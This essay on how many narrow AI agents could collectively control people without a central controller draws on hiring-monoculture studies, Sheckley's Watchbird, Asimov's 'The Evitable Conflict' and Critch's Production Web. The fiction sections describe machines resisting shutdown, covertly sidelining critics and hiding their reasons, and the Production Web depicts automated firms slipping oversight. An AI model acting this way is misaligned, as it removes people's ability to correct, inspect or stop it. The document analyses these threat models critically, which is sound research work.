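# Collective control by many limited AI agents with no central controller

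## What it means for many limited agents to be in control

Collective control by limited AI agents is a possible outcome in which many AI systems, each with a narrow job, together determine what people can do, although nobody gave them that task and none of them directs the others. Much writing on AI risk is about one very capable system seizing power. In a footnote in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) allows that several systems, each better than humans in a different field, might cooperate to take power. Collective control is a broader idea because it requires neither cooperation nor an attempt to take power.

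In this field, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as comparing fares, buying a ticket and entering it in a calendar, rather than only explaining how to book a flight. A limited agent is one whose designers have kept its goal, powers or field of action narrow, so that it can, for example, only book flights up to a certain price. These limits are an ordinary safety measure, but they apply to one agent at a time. Alignment, which means that an AI system acts as its developers or users intend, usually does too, so a thousand limited and well-aligned agents can still produce a result that none of their users wanted.

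That possibility depends on emergence, the behaviour of a whole group that no member shows or was designed to produce. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The jam also has no central controller, meaning a person, program or agent that directs all the others and is necessary for the joint outcome.

### Influence, control and domination

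Influence is the weakest of these three relations. An agent that recommends restaurants changes where people eat, but they can easily eat somewhere else. Control is harder to define, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on AI "loss of control" often don't define it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. This last condition rules out events that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. Being in control then requires four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose goals do not conflict.

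A group can have goals and be in control without a central controller. Chin and colleagues give the field of mathematics as an example. No central office approves its decisions, and nobody set it the goal of discovering mathematical truths. The goal grew out of what mathematicians did, and an observer can infer it from their behaviour. On this account, AI systems can also set goals if they act in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not they are conscious, so a group of agents with no central controller could be in control. The argument is weakest where it infers goals from behaviour. Chin and colleagues concede that attributing goals to a diffuse group is rather subjective, and with some ingenuity one can read a goal into almost any pattern that repeats.

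The other half of their account avoids the difficulty, because people can lose control without any AI gaining it. When AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, for example, the court becomes less able to do its job, even though nothing else has started running it.

Bales draws on an older distinction from the philosophy of power. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself, above all to build a flourishing life. Power-over can be harmless. A basketball coach, for example, decides who trains when and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Power-over becomes domination when it is illegitimate, and Bales suggests that legitimacy depends partly on whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it, even if the holder never does.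 People are dominated in this sense when they are subject to a power that can interfere with their choices and that they cannot check, so even a kindly master who never gives an order dominates his servants.

Bales uses "incapacitation" for the loss of power-to in daily life, as when people can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections, and "disenfranchisement" for humans' loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Power-to matters for limited agents because many of them could never give anyone orders. A program that screens loan applications, for example, can stop an applicant from doing something they wanted to do, but it cannot make them do anything. Collective control therefore means a group's lasting power to determine what other people can do, whether or not any member intends it. There is a further dispute about whether such power can amount to domination when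 there is no dominator.

### How to tell that nobody is in charge

A group has no central controller if it passes three tests:

1. No member directs all the others.
2. The outcome survives the removal of any one member.
3. No member's instructions contain the outcome.

"Member" has to include the people and programs behind the agents, or the definition would miss a hidden controller. A database that every agent consults gives no orders, but the joint behaviour may stop if somebody unplugs it, so removal needs a separate test. A designer could also program each drone in a swarm to help surround a building. The swarm would need no leader in flight and could lose any one drone, but the designer would still have chosen the outcome.

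Joint control could arise in three ways. First, side effects can add up when each agent does its own job, ignores the rest, and affects the same people. Second, agents can adjust to one another by copying or responding, as when two sellers' pricing programs each follow the other's increases. Third, agents can organise themselves into roles that nobody assigned, with some handing out work and others doing or checking it. Self-organisation can bring back something like a controller if one agent becomes the coordinator. The removal test matters most in that case. If another agent would take over the role once the coordinator was removed, the group does not depend on that particular agent.

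### Ten employers and one screen

Accumulated side effects are the easiest route to calculate, because the agents need no information about one another. Suppose ten employers each use an agent that rejects half of all applicants. If the ten screens are independent, someone who applies to all ten employers has a (1/2)^10 chance of being rejected by every one, or about 0.1%. If all ten agents use the same screen, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so the chance is 50%.

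Each employer rejects 5,120 people either way, so an auditor who visited only one would see no difference. Each agent decides who is rejected for one job, but together the agents shut half the applicants out of every job. No agent directs the others or is instructed to keep anyone out of work. If one employer and its agent were removed, the other nine would still reject the same half. The screen complicates this account, because if a single vendor runs it, switching it off ends the pattern. The vendor then starts to look like a central controller, though it never meant to be one.

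Computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed why firms might end up in it without any agreement. In its model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, which gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. At that level, both firms would do better still if they both kept their human evaluators.

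If the firm that hires second shares its rival's algorithm, it gets the runner-up on a list its rival has already used, when a fresh ranking of equal accuracy would on average have found somebody better. Greater accuracy can make up for this. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human. Write U<sub>H</sub> for the expected quality of a first hire picked by a human, U<sub>AH</sub> for that of a human-picked second hire after the algorithm has chosen first, and U<sub>HH</sub> for the same after a human has chosen first. The total quality of the two hires is then U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>AH</sub> if both firms use the algorithm and U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>HH</sub> if neither does. The second total is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. The theorem covers only the quality of hires, and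 doesn't address applicants who find themselves "locked out of the market", which Kleinberg and Raghavan mention as a separate worry.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) took up that worry under the name outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get the same result from every decision-maker. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied real applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". Of people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. If the four screens were independent and each rejected applicants at the vendor's average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would fail all four. This comparison is rough because positions differ in strictness. Bommasani and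 colleagues calculated the rate expected from independent screens position by position, and the observed rate was higher for every number of applications.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about twenty people, were rejected for all ten. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few applicants met the same model at two employers, so most of the overlap came from different models using the same stored game results. A simulation also suggests that few applicants would have been rejected wherever they applied. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. An applicant would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the screens had been independent.

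Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality, so they could not rule out that the people who failed everywhere were just weaker candidates. They point to an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. But the comparison is less informative than it looks, because the invented résumés were meant to be equally appealing, which gave the firms little basis for agreeing on whom to reject.

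The pattern apparently doesn't need a common vendor. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In a simulated job market of 20 firms, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants, independent choices would leave 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm used a randomly picked language model, around 20% got no interview.

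In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran the closest experiment yet to the ten-employer example. They gave ten language models from ten providers the same task of choosing between two applicants for a vacancy, with profiles built from US labour market data. They counted a person as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. If each model's result were a coin flip, about 1% of people (11 in 1,024) would be excluded. The models excluded 17.3%, compared with 5.6% for the same models before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

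Most of that rise came from better judgement. Post-training made the models agree more about skills and job history, and models that agree about who is qualified reject the same people. Age is a separate issue, with exclusion averaging 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because when Bone and colleagues had the models score one applicant at a time, exclusion came out at around half. But the experiment does establish that using ten separate suppliers does not guarantee ten separate opinions. The pattern would persist if any single vendor withdrew, so it passes the removal test, which the shared screen had trouble meeting.

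Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the main objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and all rankings are equally likely. A given candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or rank separately (12 of 36 possible pairs). If a firm's first choice has taken another job, the firm moves down its list, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. The ten-employer calculation assumes a fixed pass mark, and its 50% counts people who never get past a screen, so it doesn't forecast unemployment.

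Other market models are also reassuring about total welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare lost in one such hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk overall. When Kim and colleagues had simulated firms fill vacancies one for one, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the few applicants it favoured could choose among offers.

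The objection refutes the claim that shared screens put more people out of work. It doesn't resolve the question of power, because somebody or something still decides which people go without work. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the shared screen as a bottleneck, a narrow point that a person must pass through to reach many different paths in life. When agents are correlated, something close to a single judgement decides a career, which doesn't happen with varied employers. That judgement can be one that no employer chose for the market as a whole.

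### Accidents and lasting control

Suppose two delivery agents keep cancelling each other's bookings for the same loading bay until work at the warehouse stops. Both may be following their instructions exactly. A manager notices and switches one off, and the lorries move again. The agents' interaction caused an accident, but once it is over they have no control over anyone.

Correlated hiring screens, by contrast, do harm while working normally. A rejected applicant who tries again next month is likely to get much the same result, and usually cannot inspect or contest it. The screens therefore have a lasting influence over people's lives, and applicants suffer a real loss of power-to. This still falls short of irreversible control, because an employer can pay someone to read applications, and a regulator can measure how far different firms' screens agree, as Bone and colleagues recommend.

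Employers could still lose the ability to return to human screening, though, because they may dismiss their recruiters, and those who remain may forget how to judge applicants unaided. Chin and colleagues count both staff cuts and lost skills among the ways AI can weaken people's capacity to respond. When human influence slowly declines like this across the economy, culture and the state, it is called gradual disempowerment. The amount of harm does not determine whether the agents are in control. An accident can kill people and be over in a minute, while a screening system that never causes a visible incident can keep deciding who gets hired for as long as nobody is able to replace it.

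## Two stories of machines that take control together

In two science fiction stories from the early 1950s, groups of machines end up governing people, although nobody gave them that job. The stories are Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird*, published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in February 1953, and "The Evitable Conflict", the last of the linked stories in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Both work as thought experiments, in which the writer supposes that a certain machine exists and works out what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thought Experiments* uses the term "necessity refuter" for a thought experiment that describes a possible case to defeat a claim that something must be so. These stories challenge the claim that machines could govern people only if one of them, or somebody behind them, gave the orders.

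### The watchbirds

In Sheckley's story, scientists find that most people about to kill give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. A detector in a police station picks these up, but the police can't reach the scene in time. Engineers put the detector into a small flying machine, the watchbird, which dives on the would-be killer and delivers an electric shock. The US government orders watchbirds for every city and town. Seven companies build them to the same design, each supplying one part of the country.

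Some murderers don't show the signs, and without learning circuits the watchbirds could stop only an estimated 70% of murders. Gelsen, who runs one of the seven companies, objects that these circuits let a machine make decisions that belong to people. The government's representative answers that it would be unfair to let innocent people die for a philosophical scruple, and Gelsen gives way. His chief engineer, Macintyre, later tells him what the circuits contain:

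1. The watchbird's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is violence by one living organism against another, which includes "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of the victim.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
4. Some murderers don't show them.
5. The watchbird can detect these people from data that fit the definition of murder.

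Macintyre considers this foolproof. But the last condition makes the watchbirds look for new kinds of violence, and nobody has told them what a living organism is. They also share everything they learn over a wireless network, so, as the review site SFF Remembrance points out, once one watchbird expands the definition of murder, they all do.

At first this works very well. A watchbird kills a hired gunman who feels nothing about his work and so gives off none of the usual signs. Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and Gelsen tells the meat packers to mechanise. The watchbirds next stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, and hunters and fishermen. An old man stalking a fly gets a mild shock, which stops his heart. A watchbird keeps a surgeon from getting back to the operating table, and the patient dies.

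Later the watchbirds protect cars and radios, since switching one off stops its functions. They then protect crops, and finally the Earth itself, so farmers can't plough. They don't respond to the resulting famine because starvation is an omission and they look only at acts. The machines aren't malfunctioning; each extension is a fair reading of the written definition, which they apply without understanding its purpose.

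### Why a few thousand of them are enough

Washington orders a shutdown, but the watchbirds cannot all be switched off at once because, as Macintyre says, they run "independent of any central control". Staff can only turn them off one at a time, when they return for a weekly repair check. Another manufacturer disables about a quarter of its watchbirds this way. The remaining watchbirds notice and reason that, because somebody can stop a watchbird's functions, watchbirds are living organisms and switching one off is murder. They knock out an engineer who tries it and stop coming in for repairs, because their order to preserve life overrides their order to return.

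Sheckley puts the number of watchbirds only in the thousands and remarks that a billion couldn't have enforced their whole definition. They don't have to be everywhere, because people soon learn what the watchbirds punish and stop doing it. To use invented figures, suppose 5,000 watchbirds can each intervene 20 times a day, or 100,000 times in total. If a million people a day try something forbidden, each has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If fear cuts the number of attempts to 100,000, the same watchbirds can catch everyone who tries. As more people obey, the threat to the remaining rebels becomes more credible, so a force too small to stop general defiance can still control a population that rarely resists.

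Wolves and rabbits don't learn this lesson, and the watchbirds waste much of their effort on them. Sheckley calls the watchbirds' control "spasmodic". A police captain reports that homicide has risen by 50%, because the watchbirds are too busy with cars and spiders. Their count of murders has also soared, because their definition of murder now covers far more acts. They wrongly conclude that mild shocks have failed and begin shocking to kill.

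So the watchbirds determine what people can do but fail at their only purpose. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving one's goals. By that definition, the farmers have certainly lost control, but the watchbirds barely have it.

Macintyre works out that without repairs the watchbirds will wear out in six months to a year. Gelsen proposes waiting. The government refuses because parts of the country are already starving, and the companies build Hawks, faster, armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. Like the watchbirds, the Hawks learn and control themselves. Their makers leave out any restricting circuits because remote control would have been too slow. In the last lines a Hawk, built to kill one type of metal organism, discovers that there are other types of organism. The watchbirds' brutal rule would have ended on its own, but the rush to end it sooner threatens to make the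 loss of control permanent.

### The Machines

Asimov's story is set in 2052, when the world has four Regions and each has a Machine, a vast calculator that plans that Region's economy. A Machine only gives answers and can't force anyone to follow them, but people do because the answers are good. War, famine and unemployment have disappeared. The Machines are bound by Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

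Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, work on a canal in Mexico runs two months late, production falls short at the Almaden mercury mines in Spain, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries that people will lose faith in the Machines and go back to fighting. He takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology.

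Byerley has already ruled out two explanations. The director of research at US Robots, where Calvin works, says the Machines can't be faulty. He admits that no human could check, because each Machine came from ten rounds of design in which an artificial brain did the calculations for a more complicated one. No one can feed the Machines false figures either, since a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with its other data. Byerley concludes that people are disobeying the Machines. Several of those involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who dislike taking instructions from Machines, and he plans to outlaw it.

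Calvin replies that disobedience wouldn't work either, because a Machine treats it as more data. If a manager always makes 10% more steel than the Machine recommends, and the world needs 100 tons, the Machine can recommend 91 and the manager will make about 100.

Calvin argues that if the Machines can't err and nobody can disobey them, they must have intended the losses. They work for everyone at once, so they have generalised the First Law to forbid harm to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would cause the worst disruption. The Machines must therefore protect themselves, which they do by easing their opponents out of important jobs with as little harm as possible. One member of the Society lost his iodine plant after the Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning him. The canal engineer, also a member, left after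 a cave-in, insisting that the Machine had first given him a different answer. The company that ran Almaden is selling the mines.

Calvin admits that this is a guess, and the evidence for it is thin. Byerley selected a few problems from a world economy, and he doesn't know how many members of the Society had no trouble that year. The engineer's complaint favours Calvin's theory over sabotage, but a saboteur would have made the same complaint. When Byerley asked the Machine to explain the surplus steel, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this as a refusal, because the truth would hurt people's pride and the First Law forbids hurting them. If she is right, nobody will ever confirm her theory. That is a weakness in the theory, but from outside, hidden steering would look like a series of ordinary mistakes with local explanations.

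Byerley protests that if Calvin is right, humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand, and of climate and war. She says the Machines do understand these forces, and only they know what humanity's ultimate good requires. It might be great cities, a return to farming or no government at all, and the Machines will take people there without telling them. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin says it may be wonderful.

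Calvin's defence is hard to refute as a comparison of results, at least in a world where the Machines don't make mistakes, but it is much weaker as an account of power. Unlike a drought, the Machines single out their critics and demote them, and nobody can inspect their reasons or overrule them. If domination means power that people cannot check, the Machines dominate humanity however kindly they treat it. Calvin also suspects that Byerley, the only character who objects to government by machines, is himself a robot.

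### Blind force and hidden steering

The watchbirds follow a crude goal literally, and their open coercion provokes resistance. A farmer who can't harvest his grain knows exactly what is stopping him, and the government can at least send something up to shoot at it. The Machines have a goal that most people would endorse, and they pursue it by arranging for certain people to fail, which leaves no particular act to resist. All four regional officials whom Byerley interviews tell him there is no real problem.

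Both groups also come to protect themselves, though nobody designed them to, and they do so for different reasons. The watchbirds' definition of life happens to include the watchbirds, which a better definition would have prevented. The Machines protect themselves because they can't be useful to humanity if they are destroyed. This reasoning is more troubling because it doesn't depend on careless wording, and a machine could apply it to almost any goal that it expects to serve by staying switched on.

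Control without a controller requires that no member directs the others, that the outcome survives the loss of any one member, and that no member's instructions contain the outcome. Neither story fits this definition perfectly, but the watchbirds come close. None of them gives orders, and when one is lost, the others carry on and learn from the loss. Their instructions don't mention cars or ploughing, and neither the government nor the manufacturers wanted a famine.

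However, the watchbirds are hardly separate agents, because they share a design, a purpose and constantly updated definitions. Thousands of them supply about as much independent judgement as ten employers who all use the same hiring screen. If Sheckley had left out the network, one watchbird might have gone on defending radios while the others ignored it. The story does describe control without a centre, because every watchbird carries its own copy of the definitions and there is no hub to unplug. But we can learn much less from it about whether agents with different makers and different goals could also take control together.

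Asimov's Machines are more separate, because each runs its own Region and uses the other three's results only as data. No Machine directs the rest. But Asimov never shows what would happen if one disappeared. Removing the Eastern Machine would free half of humanity from its direct planning, at least until the other three adjusted. The Machines' shared instructions are a bigger problem for treating them as a case of collective control by limited agents. If every Machine must keep humanity from harm, and believes that this requires steering humanity, then each one already aims at the outcome they produce together. Calvin describes the Machines' functions as extremely limited, but four very capable systems with one shared aim look more like the cooperative takeover that Bales mentions than like a crowd of limited agents.

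Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published a few years earlier in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), does have a central controller. Its humanoid robots exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they take over businesses, driving and eventually everything else that might be risky. One of them explains that the robots are only the "senses and limbs" of a great brain on the planet Wing IV. Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* describes their inventor's efforts to destroy this master brain, which controls billions of them. He fails, but Gelsen has no central machine to attack at all. People may be no freer under the humanoids than under the watchbirds, so the lack of a central controller matters mainly because it changes what anyone could do to stop the machines.

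### What a story can and cannot show

A story can show that an outcome is coherent, meaning that its parts do not contradict each other. Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, is inclined to grant fiction in general no more than this. Literary fiction may alert readers to possibilities that are not actual but help them understand what is. Plumer also warns that fictions that seem possible often turn out not to be.

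*Watchbird* passes with one reservation. The watchbirds trade definitions over their network all day, but Sheckley never explains why Macintyre, who thinks he can design a restricting circuit, has no way to send them a correction. A company that could send out an update might have stopped the watchbirds in an afternoon. The story therefore shows that if machines can rewrite one another's definitions and their makers can't, one bad inference can spread to all of them and nobody will be able to reverse it. "The Evitable Conflict" rests on a larger assumption, that the Machines are never wrong. Without it, the surplus steel might be a mistake and not something the Machines did deliberately.

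Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that stories are no evidence that an outcome is likely. A forecaster can spread probability over many futures or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one future and fill it with detail. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. If a plot has ten turns, and each is 80% likely given the turns before it, the chance that everything happens as written is about 11%. Yudkowsky thinks readers don't believe the film or novel but still treat it as a historical case, as though the events had happened on another planet.

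Writers also choose plots for reasons other than probability. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, which may be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots but is less fun to watch. A story in which watchbirds without learning circuits stopped 70% of murders and then returned for servicing would probably also have been too dull to sell.

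Borstner and Todorovič, in *Thought Experiments, Fictions*, go further and advise against treating literary fiction as thought experiment, because its extra detail biases the reader. The old man with the weak heart certainly makes Sheckley's story more persuasive. But the reasoning holds without him, because the story still has a loosely defined goal, a network that spreads each new interpretation of it, and no way to call the machines back. The bias is therefore a reason to remove such detail from stories before using them, rather than to ignore the stories.

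*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives speculative fiction roughly this role, as a way to find and sharpen questions that fiction can't settle. Experiments could address some of these questions. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose studying how people would behave with technologies that don't exist yet, while conceding that such studies face serious threats to validity. An experimenter could test how quickly people give up a harmless activity that a machine punishes only now and then. It is harder to test whether a society would build watchbirds, and keep using them after they struck down the first slaughterhouse worker. That depends on the pressures on the people who make and buy the machines, such as the competition between companies that drives Andrew Critch's scenarios.

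## The argument that competition takes control away from people

Ordinary competition between companies could take the economy out of human hands, even if no company or AI system tried to seize it. AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) makes this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* through several short stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. A "multipolar" world has several powerful actors instead of one.

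### The Production Web

In the main story, technology companies start selling "management assistants", programs that read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle disputes between colleagues. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.

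The most automated firms complete deals faster than anyone else, and a small economy forms among them. Its material suppliers, builders, utilities and robot factories need nothing from companies outside it. Critch calls this network the production web. One member adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

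At first people have little reason to complain, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Low prices also protect the companies in court, since competition law is mainly about harm to consumers. Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much, because the companies have stopped using banks and leave no records to trace. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out, which kills people but not machines.

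As an argument, the story has six premises:

1. Software can take over the work of running a company, one job at a time.
2. Companies that hand over more of this work outcompete companies that hand over less.
3. Automated companies can eventually supply one another with everything they need.
4. Banks, courts and governments can't keep up with these companies, or have reasons not to try.
5. What the companies actually pursue differs from what people need.
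6. It makes little difference which company or program takes which step.

If all six claims are true, people lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Critics have mostly disputed the claims that companies under human supervision must lose the competition and that automated companies must stop serving their owners.

The story meets the three tests for having no central controller. No company directs the others, rivals would take over the business of any company that closed, and nobody's instructions include using up the oxygen. But the companies are limited agents only in a loose sense. Each has a narrow goal, roughly to maximise production in its own industry, but can do almost anything to achieve it.

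### Why it isn't enough to fix one company

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look at something, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the route, but that person may change along the way, so the process is also agent-agnostic. Someone who wants to keep a single friend out of the restaurant may therefore find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

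Critch illustrates his point by retelling the Production Web with the roles assigned differently, and every version ends the same way. In one version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In another, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Some people ask governments to shut the companies down, but governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

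Competitive pressure keeps automation going even when a company tries to slow it. Suppose the worried board of a steel company orders its software to wait for human approval of every contract. Its customers' software requires an answer within seconds, so the customers buy their steel elsewhere. The board can drop the rule or watch the company shrink as a rival takes its customers. Either way, the steel industry ends up as automated as before. Making the company's software more obedient wouldn't help, because it was already obeying the board.

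Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve the agents, and he thinks both are arguably necessary. He doesn't say how much pressure would be tolerable, and admits that this needs more work. He also supports a proposal for companies to compete at supplying good regulation, which would use the same kind of pressure to protect people, so he doesn't think every robust process is harmful.

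Critch wrote all of the retellings and chose each ending, so they show which details the argument can do without, but not that the ending is likely. Real markets do punish slow companies, but they also work within rules, and a rule that binds every company doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. For example, child labor laws stop factory owners in rich countries from undercutting rivals by employing ten-year-olds, however fierce the competition. The process is robust only to the extent that such a rule is hard to make and to enforce everywhere that matters.

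Several writers made similar arguments before Critch. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander asked what keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer was Moloch, an ancient god he used to represent competition that makes people sacrifice whatever else they value. Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" (2016) described a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described AI systems that become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while people slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. Critch mainly added that the agents are interchangeable.

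### What one percentage point does

A made-up example shows how this kind of selection works. Suppose an economy has two equally productive sectors of equal size. The lean sector reinvests everything and grows at 5% a year. The generous sector gives up one percentage point of growth to spend on human purposes, such as safety checks and long holidays, so it grows at 4%. After 100 years the lean sector is (1.05/1.04)<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.6, times as large as the generous one. The generous sector's share of the economy has fallen from 50% to about 28%, although nobody attacked it or took anything from it.

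People would lose control slowly this way. At these rates, the generous sector would need about 480 years to shrink to 1% of the economy. Faster growth would speed this up. If the sectors grew at 50% and 40% a year, the lean one would be 2.6 times as large as the generous one after 14 years.

The people whom the generous sector supports also get much richer, because a sector that grows at 4% for a century becomes about fifty times as large. Their loss is relative, and it matters most for things that both sectors want and nobody can make more of, such as land or political influence. Someone whose budget has grown fifty-fold will still be outbid by someone whose budget has grown 130-fold.

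### Christiano's objection

Christiano challenged the argument in the comments under Critch's post. He pointed out that a company whose software serves its owners will also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it can. Owners who care about human flourishing can invest as much as owners who care only about growth, and still receive the proceeds. Competition therefore implies that companies will produce and save a lot, but it doesn't determine what people eventually do with the wealth. In the two-sector example, somebody owns the lean sector and could sell part of it after 100 years to build hospitals.

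Christiano questioned how the owners would lose their companies. He argued that an automated chief executive working for the board should warn it that every company is heading for a disaster that none of them wants. If food runs short, systems that work for people should put as much effort into growing food as into building factories. Since Critch's systems don't do this, either they are misaligned and the remedy is to align them, or their owners have failed to reach a bargain and the story should explain why. Christiano added that Critch's argument would also seem to apply to trade between people, which he thinks mostly produces things that people want.

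Christiano also thinks that people who spend resources on looking after others would lose little ground to competitors who don't. He estimated that if you saved 95% of your income while everyone else saved 99%, your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument. Taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers. He finds it more plausible that competition would lead to catastrophe through war and insecure property, and would look for treaties that could prevent them.

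Another researcher, Carl Shulman, added that the United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world's economy and an even larger part of its AI industry. These governments regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die.

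Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on it, and competition law may even make agreement harder. Small imperfections can then add up to a large one. Critch noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This arithmetic assumes that errors compound and that nobody corrects them, which is part of what the two men disagree about.

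Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company whose shares they also own.

Christiano disagreed. He considered software that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment, the problem alignment researchers are trying to prevent. He also questioned Critch's claim that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other and overwhelm everyone else. He asked why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate better than America and China, since a firm that gave its know-how to foreign rivals would lose to a firm that sold it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices, but if that benefits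 both companies, their owners would presumably welcome it too.

Christiano is right about the story as Critch wrote it. In it, the companies' "true objectives" are opaque products of their training, and Critch accepted in the discussion that one could call such companies misaligned. So the Production Web is not a case of perfectly aligned agents together destroying humanity. But competition may be why companies settle for imperfect alignment. Both men also agreed that well-aligned systems can still be bad at bargaining.

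The remaining dispute is largely about how much human supervision slows a company down. Most owners can keep supervision in place for a very long time if it lowers growth by one percentage point, but hardly any can if waiting for a human makes their company a thousand times slower than its rivals. Neither side had measurements. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power, but these were personal judgements, not calculations.

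The objection also applies only to people who own something. Someone who lives on wages has no proceeds to collect when the wages stop. Even owners depend on the state to enforce their claims against companies much more capable than the owners themselves.

### How society could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and at least somewhat cooperative. We rarely notice this dependence because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence disappears, and deliberate steering becomes harder too.

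The economy depends on people as workers and customers. People spend their wages, so companies have a reason to make what people want. Workers can also strike. As AI takes over more jobs, a smaller share of the economy's income goes to wages, and consumers have less influence over what companies produce. A company that sells computer chips to automated companies, which use them to design better chips, can grow for a long time without selling anything to a human.

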